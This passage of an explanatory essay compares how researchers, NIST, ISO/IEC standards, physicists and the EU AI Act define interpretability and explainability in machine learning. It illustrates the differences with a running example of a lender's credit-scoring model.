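His medical example is a system that advises doctors on whether to prescribe antibiotics for an infection of the nose or throat. It uses logistic regression, like the lender's formula. For one patient, it estimates a 5% to 10% chance that the infection is bacterial and recommends neither antibiotics nor further tests.

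An explanation would list the patient's symptoms, such as fever, cough and swollen lymph nodes, multiply each by its coefficient, and add the results to get 5% to 10%. The doctor would learn from an interpretation that antibiotics are very unlikely to help, could cause unpleasant side effects, and, when used unnecessarily, could harm other people by encouraging resistant bacteria.

The model estimates only the chance of a bacterial infection, so its calculation doesn't include the side effects or the resistance. Those reasons come from medical knowledge and from values that the designers would have to collect from users. The interpretation therefore gives the doctor good reasons to follow the advice, but some of them are not part of the model's calculation. A doctor can also accept all of them and still prescribe, for instance because this patient is especially vulnerable to bacterial infection.

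The line between the two is harder to draw in Broniatowski's other main example, an algorithm that recommends rejecting a rental applicant. His interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because they have no rental history, so they should build one. His explanation gives the algorithm's coefficients and shows that the applicant's result fell below the threshold. But he also gives "Your application was rejected because you don't have a rental history" as an explanation a person might offer, and this is nearly the same as the interpretation. The advice to build a rental history is also useful only if the algorithm counted its absence against the applicant, which is a fact about the mechanism.

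### How strongly the psychology supports the definitions

Considerable evidence supports the difference between gist and verbatim representations. Broniatowski cites studies in which people could recognise both forms of the same information but preferred to decide using the gist. Experts rely on gist more than novices do, at least in their own field. NASA engineers, for example, sorted options into "costly" and "costless" when deciding whether to launch cargo missions. Other studies found that people had more confidence in models, and understood them better, when the presentation emphasised the gist.

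People also differ in how much detail they want and can use. Those who are good with numbers make more use of precise figures, and some people enjoy mental effort more than others. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of interpretability or explainability can apply to everyone, but that researchers might develop one for a particular audience.

Nearly all this evidence comes from research on memory, reading, medical decisions and risky choices. He cites one study for the claim that interpreting and explaining a model's output are distinct processes. He co-authored that study and calls its data preliminary. He also infers from the wider research that a system designed to be more interpretable may become less explainable to users without training in data science.

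The experiments also cannot show which word should name which process. They give designers a reason to provide both the meaning of an output and an account of its mechanism, but the findings would be the same if everyone swapped the two words. Miller, who also draws on psychology, uses "explanation" for something selective and fitted to the listener, which is closer to what Broniatowski calls an interpretation.

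Broniatowski finds further support in engineering. Jens Rasmussen studied how engineers think about complex systems such as nuclear power stations, and found that they move between levels of description. Broniatowski applies this to a system that recommends loans:

| Level | In the loan system |
|---|---|
| Purpose | recommending loans |
| Abstract function | determining a credit score |
| General function | running a deep neural network |
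| Physical function | computation |
| Physical form | workstation and data storage |

The answer to a "why?" question about one level comes from the level above, and the answer to a "how?" question comes from the level below. The same statement can therefore answer both. For example, "It determines a credit score" answers a loan officer who asks how the system recommends loans and an engineer who asks why the network is there. So whether a statement counts as an interpretation or an explanation depends partly on which level the question is about.

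### NIST's framework

NIST adopted the distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of what the designers built it to do.

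The chapter also distinguishes three terms by the questions they can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened", explainability can answer "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability can answer "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka reverse the last two, assigning "how?" to interpretability and "why?" to explainability.

The word "why" also makes NIST's definition less clear. If a borrower asks why they were refused a loan, a natural answer is "Your missed payments lowered the score by 3 points." That answer describes the mechanism, so it would belong to explainability under the chapter's main definition.

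NIST has used "explanation" more broadly elsewhere. In August 2020, Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* reported on a NIST draft that required systems to give evidence or reasons for every output. These explanations had to be understandable to individual users and correctly reflect the process behind the output. Jonathon Phillips, who co-wrote the draft, said that an explanation that satisfied an engineer might not work for someone with a different background. The draft's explanations thus had to do much of what Broniatowski later assigned to interpretation.

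When NIST invited comments on the draft, Andrew Clark of the company Monitaur asked it to add interpretability as a separate property. Clark (2020), in *Comment Template for First Public Draft of Four Principles of Explainable Artificial*, defined interpretability as the ability to find out how a model is constructed and makes decisions, and explainability as the ability to understand a model's result. NIST's 2023 framework includes both terms but gives them roughly the opposite meanings. The framework refers readers to both the "Four Principles" publication and Broniatowski's report, which use "explanation" differently.

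NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), so the wording of the two definitions may change. A White House plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change, but none of these topics concerns the definitions.

### Three definitions in international standards

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies that publish jointly on information technology, have defined explainability in at least three ways.

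ISO/IEC's technical report for software testers, *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (TR 29119-11, 2020), defines interpretability as the "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works" and explainability as the level of understanding how the system came up with a given result. This resembles the difference between asking how a lender's model works and asking why it rejected a particular applicant.

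The word "technology" makes the definition of interpretability ambiguous. A tester who has taken a course on neural networks understands how the technology works in general, but may not know what the lender's particular network has learned. If that general knowledge were enough, every neural network would be equally interpretable to that tester. The definitions also don't specify whose understanding a tester should measure.

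ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is the joint vocabulary for the whole field. According to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, by the French telecoms company Orange, the standard defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors that influence its results in a way that humans can understand. ITI (2022), a trade association for technology companies, adopted the same definition so that its members and others would use the word consistently. It added that people often use "interpretability" interchangeably with "explainability", and that an explanation need not show that the system's decision was the best one.

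The word "express" suggests that the system does something, similar to the active characteristic described in the 2020 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. A formula printed on paper might therefore not meet the definition, even if everyone could read it.

A newer specification, ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), avoids this problem. It defines explainability as the property that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. According to a note, methods for explainability include both those that enable interpretations and those that produce explanations. The specification therefore covers legible models and post-hoc methods, so the lender's printed formula would qualify for any audience that can read it.

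The introduction to TS 6254 acknowledges that the field's terms are inconsistent. TS 6254 uses "explainability" as an umbrella term to help people comply with legal requirements "labelled one way or another". It refers readers to ISO/IEC 22989 for concepts and copies that standard's definition of a stakeholder, but it words the definition of explainability differently. Even organisations that follow ISO and IEC documents therefore need to check which document a requirement refers to.

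### Structure and domain knowledge in physics

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler's June 2026 review, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, defines interpretability as the ability to understand, or at least approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. This concerns the model's structure. Explainability concerns the model's scientific content and is the ability to connect that understanding to what people already know about the subject (domain knowledge).

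They illustrate the difference with Newton's law of gravity, which includes a constant that physicists have to measure. The law would be just as interpretable if the constant were completely different, because its form would be the same. The measured value is part of what connects the law to the world.

The lender's formula shows what this means for a loan. Suppose the weight on each missed payment were +1.5 instead of −1.5. The applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments would score

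z = −1 + 2 + 3 = 4

and the estimated probability of repayment would be about 98%. Anyone with a calculator could still follow the formula, so it would be as interpretable as before. But it would imply that missing payments makes people more likely to repay, which conflicts with what lenders know about borrowers. The formula would not be explainable in the physicists' sense until someone found a reason for the odd weight.

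Doctors found such a reason for the model's prediction that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Seeing that asthma lowered the predicted risk counts as interpretability, while connecting this to the intensive treatment those patients had received counts as explainability.

Gambhir and colleagues classify models such as Newtonian gravity and shallow decision trees as both interpretable and explainable. A network that analyses images may be partly interpretable without being explainable, if physicists can see which patterns it responds to but cannot relate those patterns to anything physical. Gambhir and colleagues think that proprietary language models are neither interpretable nor explainable, and that anything explainable must be at least partly interpretable.

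How much interpretability and explainability physicists need depends on their purpose. For example, when they train a model to imitate a slow simulation and get the same results faster, they do not have to follow the details of the imitation, but they do need to relate its limits to the physics it is meant to reproduce. Interpretability matters most when colleagues need to be able to repeat and repair an analysis. A scientific discovery requires both properties, because others have to check the result and compare it with existing knowledge.

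Gambhir et al. and Broniatowski both compare their ideas to the length of a description, but they measure different descriptions. For Gambhir et al., a model is more interpretable if its own description is shorter, so the lender's model with three numbers is more interpretable than a network with thousands of weights. Broniatowski considers how briefly someone can convey what matters to a person with a certain background, so "high risk" is a short description for a loan officer, whatever the size of the model that produced it.

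### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses both "interpret" and "explanation" in requirements that will bind lenders. Its list of definitions includes neither interpretability nor explainability.

Article 13 concerns high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The provider is usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a bank. The provider must make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must also describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output.

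The article thus requires that a bank be able to interpret the output, which is close to NIST's sense of the word. It does not explicitly require that the bank be able to follow every step inside the model. But the bank may need to know something about how the model produced a score to use it appropriately, so the wording could also require some understanding of the mechanism.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A list of weights would probably not be clear and meaningful to most borrowers. An accurate account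 of the model might also be insufficient if it left out what the bank's staff did with the score.

An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date covers credit assessment, so Article 13 will apply in the lender's case from then. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system counting as high-risk, so a refused borrower may have little use for it before December 2027.

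### The definitions side by side

| Source | Interpretability | Explainability | Whose understanding counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski and NIST | what an output means for the system's purpose | the mechanism behind an output | mainly users and regulators for meaning, developers for mechanism |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | how the underlying technology works | how the system reached a given result | not stated |
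| ISO/IEC 22989 | not mentioned in the definition | the system expresses the important factors behind its results | people in general |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | comes under "explainability" as an umbrella term | an audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | a given audience |
| Gambhir and colleagues | the model's structure and inner workings | the link between the model and domain knowledge | scientists who use the model |
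| EU AI Act | no definition, but deployers must be able to interpret outputs | no definition, but affected people can ask for explanations | the deployer in Article 13, the affected person in Article 86 |

In the refused loan example, the sentence "The formula subtracts 1.5 from the score for each missed payment" describes the inner workings of the model. NIST and the physicists agree on that and differ only in the term they use, which is explainability for NIST and interpretability for the physicists.

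Other sentences about the refusal divide the sources differently:

| Sentence | NIST | TR 29119-11 | Physicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The formula subtracts 1.5 for each missed payment." | explainability | interpretability | interpretability |
| "Your two missed payments took 3 points off your score." | explainability | explainability | interpretability |
| "The lender considers a loan to you too risky at present." | interpretability | neither | neither |
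| "The weight makes sense because people who miss payments often lack savings." | could be either | neither | explainability |

The classification under TR 29119-11 depends on reading "technology" to include the lender's particular formula. Under NIST's definitions, the last sentence could be an interpretation or an explanation. Broniatowski wants interpretations to draw on background knowledge, but he also counts a landlord's similar remark about people without rental histories as a causal explanation.

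Under ISO/IEC 22989, the sentence about the two missed payments would contribute to explainability because it expresses an important factor in terms most people can understand. Under TS 6254, the lender would first have to specify the audience, because the same sentence might be enough for an applicant but not for an auditor who wants to know how the formula treats everyone else.

Under Article 13, a bank would need to know that a score of −2 means a 12% chance of repayment, and how much to rely on that estimate. Under Article 86, it would have to tell the applicant about the missed payments and the bank's procedure, for example that the formula made the decision and no loan officer reviewed it.

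### When someone reads a requirement in the wrong sense

Suppose a bank's contract for a credit model requires the model to be "interpretable". The bank's auditors want to follow how the model works. The supplier uses NIST's definition and delivers a neural network with a screen that labels each score "low risk", "medium risk" or "high risk" and advises loan officers what to do next. The supplier can show that loan officers understand these outputs, so it has met the requirement as it understood the term. But the auditors still cannot tell whether the network rejects applicants for typing their names in capital letters.

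Conversely, a consumer organisation might use "explainable" to mean that applicants receive reasons they can understand and act on, while a supplier that reads the word in NIST's sense could provide the coefficients and the full calculation. These would help a developer, but Broniatowski himself expects people without expertise in machine learning to find such detail confusing.

A supplier that used the physicists' definition might instead commission a study of why missed payments predict default. Even if the study were sound, the applicant might not learn from it how many points they lost for the missed payments, or what result would have led to approval.

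Credit law shows why it matters to specify what information must be given. American lenders must disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit and, in the words of Regulation B as quoted by Broniatowski, "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that gave only the gist, "You are too high a risk", would name no factors, and one that disclosed a formula with hundreds of inputs would name every factor without identifying the principal ones. Whichever term a lender uses, it must select the main factors that actually contributed to the decision.

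Whoever writes a requirement can prevent these misunderstandings by stating who has to understand what, and how someone will check it. The bank's contract could require that auditors be able to identify every input that affects a decision and test what happens when that input changes. A screen of risk labels would not meet that requirement, even if the supplier considered the labels an interpretation.

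## Whether either property implies the other, and whether two words are needed

If a bank's auditors can follow how a credit model works, it may seem obvious that someone can also explain its decisions. Researchers disagree even about this. Zhong, in a paper from October 2026, sorts the literature into three positions, which amount to these claims:

- If a model is interpretable, it is explainable.
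- If a model is explainable, it is interpretable, but an interpretable model may not be explainable.
- The two words mean the same thing, so each property trivially implies the other.

Zhong lists Rudin, Lipton, and Montavon and colleagues under the view that interpretable models are explainable, Gilpin and colleagues under the opposite view, and Miller among those who use the words interchangeably. The review was selective, so it cannot show how common each view is. Zhong also says that the first view makes interpretability a "prerequisite" for explainability, but that would mean that every explainable model is interpretable, which is the converse claim.

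People can follow a model to varying degrees, so anyone who tests these claims has to say who must follow the model and how much of it.

### Models that people can follow but not explain

Suppose a lender replaces its model with a short rule list and loses the document that says what the inputs mean:

1. If V17 is above 3 and V4 is 0, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if V9 is above 12, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

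A clerk can work out each of the list's decisions in seconds. But an applicant who is told "We refused you because V17 was above 3 and V4 was 0" gets an accurate account that is no use to them. The list is explainable if explainability requires only an accurate account, but not if the applicant has to understand that account. In the second case the list is interpretable without being explainable, so the claim that interpretable models are explainable fails.

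A defender of the claim could reply that the list is not interpretable, because in Lipton's terms it is simulatable but not decomposable. So the example is a counterexample only if being able to work through a model is enough to make it interpretable.

Developers do build models with inputs like these. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) reviewed 106 papers that discussed whether a model's inputs were interpretable. In five, the authors said outright that their method generated uninterpretable inputs. Another 47 mentioned interpretable inputs only briefly, without saying how or why they were chosen.

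A model's inputs can also have clear names but come from a black box. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a system that rates the credibility of websites. A large language model labels each article on a site as factual, mixed or misleading, and also checks it for bias, propaganda and deceptive titles. The system totals these results, giving newer articles more weight, and passes the totals to a five-level decision tree, which the researchers chose for its "inherent interpretability".

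An article from the site's most recent year has a weight of 1, one from the year before has a weight of 1/2, and one from the year before that has a weight of 1/3. If a site has factual articles from 2026 and 2025 and a misleading one from 2024, the misleading share is (1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or about 18%. Anyone can check this figure and follow it through the tree. But the site's owner will probably want to know why the system labeled the 2024 article misleading, and that depends on the language model. The model writes a justification for each label, but these justifications can be unfaithful. The tree is interpretable but the whole system is not, so a claim of interpretability should specify what is interpretable as well as to whom.

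*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) proposes distinguishing kinds of interpretability by the parts of machine learning that people want to explain and the parts they use to explain them. In the credibility system, the tree explains the rating but not the labels.

A model can also be readable without answering someone's question. Zhong points out that a linear model or rule list shows its structure but does not select a comparison or present the result. This objection is weaker, because someone who can read the model can work out the comparison, but it does show that an interpretable model still needs a person or program to produce the explanation.

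### Explanations of models that nobody can follow

A simpler example shows that a model can be explainable without being interpretable. Nobody can follow the lender's neural network, but the lender can change each refused application and rerun it until the network approves it. The changes that led to approval give the applicant a true counterfactual explanation.

*Clarifying Model Transparency* (Raj, 2025) also concludes that an interpretable model is "by nature explainable" but that an explainable model need not be interpretable. Its examples are a network that recognises handwritten digits and language models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. For the digits, a standard method highlights the pixels that contributed most to a prediction of "7", but the network remains as opaque as before.

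The film example is less convincing. The review was classified as positive, but the words that the explanation displays, including "cheap" and "least", all counted against that classification, so a reader would not learn why the review came out positive. The lender's counterfactuals are more convincing because running the network once confirms each one.

Gilpin and colleagues could answer that these counterfactuals do not make the network explainable. According to Sokol and Flach, Gilpin and colleagues want explanations to answer "why" questions until no more can be asked. The refused applicant can still ask why missed payments mattered so much, and the lender has no answer. *Transparency as design publicity* likewise argues that counterfactuals and other post-hoc explanations give only a partial understanding of the features that matter for judging whether a system is justified.

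Gilpin and colleagues require an explainable model to have a description that is both understandable and complete. Under this definition, every explainable model is interpretable, and a model with an understandable but incomplete description is interpretable without being explainable. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, says that explanations of deep networks are often incomplete in this way. People can understand them, but there is no fuller explanation that is faithful to the network's computation. He thinks giving such explanations is broadly the right approach to networks that nobody can follow.

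Raj appears to conflict with Gilpin and colleagues and with Zerilli because they apply "interpretable" to different things. Raj applies it to a model, while the others apply it to a description of a model. A network can be uninterpretable in Raj's sense and still have an interpretable description, so both views can be right.

The audience matters too, even when a system is fully documented. If the lender publishes all 2,000 rules of a lending program and defines every input, a specialist can trace any decision, but a typical applicant would give up after a few pages. The specialist can still tell the applicant which rule applied. The program is therefore both interpretable and explainable to the specialist, but only explainable to the applicant.

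### The physicists' claim that one combination does not exist

Gambhir and colleagues, who are physicists, define explainability as the ability to map "our interpretation of a model" onto existing domain knowledge. On this definition, explaining a model requires interpreting it first. They write that explainable but uninterpretable models "do not exist", because someone has to identify a component or behaviour of the model before relating it to what scientists know.

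One difficult case is an extremely detailed calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force, which involves integrals that are almost impossible to do. Physicists can still recognise some features of the result, such as how it scales with the strength of the force. A second difficult case is a neural network that imitates a slow simulation. Its inner workings are opaque, but physicists can vary the noise in its inputs and see how it responds.

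Gambhir and colleagues count both as partly interpretable. By that standard, the lender's network is partly interpretable once someone reruns one application and records the change. Their claim then excludes only models about which nobody has learned anything, which few people would call explainable anyway. If interpretability instead requires someone to follow most of a model's workings, the imitation network is a counterexample, because they say that such a network needs little interpretability but that explainability is crucial for it.

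AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, fits their scheme awkwardly. They list it among models that are neither interpretable nor explainable, but in a footnote they explain its predictions using biological knowledge: parts of a protein that lie close together tend to have correlated histories of mutation, and the program's design uses this. They add that anyone who can discuss this mechanism has already interpreted some of AlphaFold's structure. That defends their rule, but it also means they put AlphaFold in the wrong category.

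### How the answer changes with the definitions

| What interpretability and explainability mean | Does interpretable imply explainable? | Does explainable imply interpretable? |
|---|---|---|
| A person can follow the model; someone can give an account of it | yes, for people who can follow the model | no, since a black box can have true counterfactuals |
| Gilpin and colleagues: people can understand a description; the description is also complete | no | yes, by definition |
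| Gambhir and colleagues: the model's structure; its link to domain knowledge | no | yes, at least partly, by definition |
| Raj: understanding the whole model; accounts mainly of single outputs | yes | no |
| Miller: the same property | yes | yes |
| NIST: what an output means; the mechanism behind it | no | no |

Under NIST's definitions, neither property implies the other. A screen that labels applicants "high risk" can convey what an output means without showing how the model produced it, and a page of coefficients can do the reverse. The lender's models are the same in every row, so someone who claims that one property implies the other says little about machine learning until they define both.

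### How people use the words

The interview study by Dhaini and colleagues looks most closely at how people who work with these methods use the terms. The researchers contacted 94 specialists in language software, of whom 14 were interested, and found a fifteenth participant through a referral. The 15 worked in nine countries, had two to ten years' experience, and spoke to the researchers by video call between December 2023 and September 2024. The participant list has ten people from industry and five from universities, but the discussion of the study's limitations gives the numbers as nine and six.

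One of the ten participants who tied interpretability to a model's internals cited understanding "how model's weights are updated", which concerns training more than the finished model. Participants saw explainability as the broader term, even if they also thought the two words were interchangeable. They associated it with particular predictions, the reasons for them and explanations for end users. People from industry used the terms more consistently than academics. Most participants wanted common definitions, and one said these would be especially important for tools that affect people's lives.

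Dhaini and colleagues use "explainability" for both ideas in the rest of the paper, for simplicity. People who agree to an interview about explainability may have thought about the terms more than most of their colleagues.

Larger counts cover more papers but reveal less about what the words mean. Doran and colleagues searched conference proceedings for strings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh", and noted the words that appeared nearby. In papers from a leading natural language processing conference, words about explaining often occurred with "features", "examples" and "words". Such a search can show what people write about, but it would count "we interpret the results" alongside "an interpretable model".

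*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) counted papers by the terms in their titles and abstracts. It warns that these papers often use "interpretability" to mean what it calls explainability, but do not use "explainability" to mean what it calls interpretability. Rudin and colleagues disagree, reporting that papers with either word in the title are sometimes about the other subject, which makes the literature hard to follow "even for us". Some authors also swap the questions that the two terms usually answer. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of how explanations affect people's decisions, says interpretability answers "why?" and explainability answers "how?".

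*Position*, a July 2026 paper that calls for firmer foundations in explainability research, concludes that without formal definitions, the only way to tell whether a paper studies explainability is to see whether it claims to. The evidence therefore suggests that many people link interpretability with a model's insides, but readers can't assume that a particular author does.

### Whether people could do without interpretability

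The philosopher Maya Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical feature makes an algorithm interpretable. She adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination, and that they may be able to achieve that goal in other ways. By treating interpretability as the problem, she writes, researchers artificially limit the solutions they consider.

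Her strongest example is discrimination. If someone suspects that the lender's network treats women unfairly, an investigator can compare refusal rates and errors for women and men, then rerun applications with only the sex changed. The investigator can do both without understanding how the network reaches its decisions.

*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* points out that following the model may not be enough when its inputs look harmless. The lender's original formula, which uses only income and missed payments, approves anyone with a clean record who earns at least 20,000. Suppose that 90% of the men and 70% of the women with clean records earn that much. The lender then refuses 10% of these men and 30% of these women. Nobody could discover this difference by reading the formula, because the difference depends on the applicants' incomes.

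Krishnan also separates the cause of an output from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with a person who is asked for the reason behind an answer and describes how their neurons are firing. The description might be accurate, but it would not show that the answer was good.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, find Krishnan's case for other solutions compelling but do not think it follows that people should stop defining interpretability, especially while so many authors confuse it with explainability. Krishnan herself says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

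Her argument is also weaker when someone wants the information itself. A refused applicant who asks for the reason would not learn it from evidence that the lender treats men and women equally. And investigators can test only for problems they have thought of. Comparing women and men would probably not reveal that a network refuses people who type their names in capital letters, but someone who could read the model might notice it.

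Some researchers accept Krishnan's focus on aims without giving up on interpretability. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical models matters to the extent that it undermines efforts to make sure a model works beyond its training data and to help clinicians make good decisions with it. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers who use mechanistic interpretability for safety should compare it with other methods for the same goal. Such comparisons can test her objection. If a simple check of outputs finds a dangerous behaviour as reliably as months of work on a network's internals, the developer can use the check instead.

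### Explaining something and making it understandable

Erasmus and colleagues argue that neural networks are already explainable. They start from standard accounts of scientific explanation, including one in which an explanation is a valid deduction from laws and facts. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. The premises are the image's pixel values, all the network's weights and connections, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. Together they imply that the network will classify the image as "dense".

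Nobody could hold that deduction in mind, but it is still valid, and adding layers would only make it longer. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes the explanation of a network harder to understand but never makes the network less explainable. Understanding depends on the person as well as the explanation.

They then define interpretation as something people do to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. Suppose an explanation of the mammogram network refers to a variable *v*. A radiologist cannot understand the explanation until someone finds out that *v* stands for radiologically white tissue and rewrites it in those terms. The lender's rules about V17 and V4 need the same kind of rewriting.

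Another way to interpret an explanation is to narrow it. If a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, someone who cares only about positive numbers can use the simpler explanation that the output equals the input. A surrogate model is an interpretation made by approximation. On this account, an interpretable model must be explainable, because an interpretation needs an explanation to start from.

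Philosophers who think that what counts as an explanation depends on its audience would object that a list of millions of weights explains nothing if it leaves everyone as puzzled as before. Erasmus and colleagues reply that an explanation is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. People can explain things they do not understand, as students often do while learning.

Erasmus and colleagues' distinction is clear, but it makes "explainable" almost useless as a requirement, because any lender with a neural network could meet it by keeping a copy of the weights. They would say that people who call for explainable AI should ask for understandable explanations instead. That may be right, but a law or contract that already says "explainable" would require almost nothing of the lender.

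Sokol and Flach take the opposite approach and make understanding part of the definition. Under their definition, someone has to reason about transparent information, using background knowledge, until they understand it. Either the explainer or the recipient can do this reasoning.

A small decision tree is explainable to people who know how to read trees and what the inputs mean. A large tree is just as open to inspection, but most people can no longer reason about it, so a program has to do that for them, for example by finding the nearest endpoint with a different prediction. If a loan applicant's path through the tree includes ten tests and that endpoint differs only in the result of the last one, the lender can report just that difference.

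Background knowledge affects how people understand even simple models. Sokol and Flach cite a study in which people without technical expertise saw a diagram of a decision tree and wrongly assumed that the input at the top was the most important. They add that someone can carry out a model's steps without understanding them, as the clerk does with the coded rules. They suggest checking people's understanding by questioning them, much as a teacher would.

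A model can therefore be transparent without being explainable to a particular group. This fits the experiments in which people saw a model's coefficients and still missed its mistakes. Oddly, it also means that a model could become explainable after its users take a course, without any change to the model. The lender could not promise explainability in general and could only report which people had understood which explanations.

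Zhong distinguishes "sense-reading", making sense of information one receives, from "sense-giving", conveying meaning to another person. For example, a loan officer reads a model's output and tells the applicant about it, and the applicant then has to make sense of what the officer said. Interpretability is how far an observer can gain a meaningful understanding of something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an outcome understandable.

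Zhong applies interpretability separately to the data, the model and the explanation, so we can describe the coded rule list without deciding whether it is interpretable overall. The clerk can interpret the model, nobody can interpret the data, and the applicant cannot interpret the explanation.

The weak point is the word "intended", because a letter that no applicant understands could still count as evidence of explainability if the lender meant it to be clear. Zhong acknowledges that conveying an account does not guarantee understanding, and leaves accuracy and benefit to the user for separate tests. Only Zhong applied the framework to the example methods, so it is not yet known whether others would apply it the same way.

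### Two words, one or neither

The best reason to keep two words is that a model people can follow differs from a black box with an explanation attached, and the difference can affect someone's life. The lender's formula lets an auditor check every possible decision, while the counterfactuals about the network cover only the cases someone has run. Rudin and colleagues want separate terms so that nobody overlooks the option of building an interpretable model. However, authors have given the two words opposite meanings, so anyone who uses both has to define them.

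Using one word for both properties would match the habits of many researchers and make it harder to miss relevant work. A modifier could still mark the difference. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* calls a model "inherently explainable" if people can derive explanations from it without an added method. By this definition, FICO's credit-scoring model is inherently explainable, but CreditOptics, a neural network that also scores credit, is not. However, the modifier is easy to drop, and a lender could truthfully advertise either model as "explainable" without the customer knowing which kind it was.

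The alternative is to drop both words and state who must be able to do what, and with which information. This follows Krishnan's advice to discuss the aims directly. For a credit model, a bank might require that:

- a refused applicant can name, from the letter alone, one change that would have led to approval, which the bank confirms by running the model again;
- a loan officer who sees a score can tell whether the case needs a second opinion;
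- an auditor with full access can identify every input that is able to change a decision.

The bank can test each of these requirements without anyone first agreeing on a definition. The formula would easily meet the requirement for auditors. The network might meet the one for applicants but fail the one for auditors, so the bank can still describe the difference between the two models without using either word.

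Such statements are long, and each suits one kind of decision. Researchers also need a name for what they study, and the two words can still be useful as labels. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* notes that neither word has a formal definition, then surveys a large body of methods under them. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, count clarifying the notion of interpretability among the main tasks for philosophers, along with explaining why it is valuable.

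A list of requirements also covers only what its writer thought to include. If the bank had left out the requirement about auditors, the network that refuses people for typing their names in capitals could have passed. Someone who asks for a model that people can follow is partly asking for protection against faults nobody has thought of yet, which is hard to write as a test. Specific requirements are still better for a contract or a regulation, because a supplier cannot satisfy them by picking a convenient definition. The bank could also require that the auditor get time to study the model without a list of things to look for.
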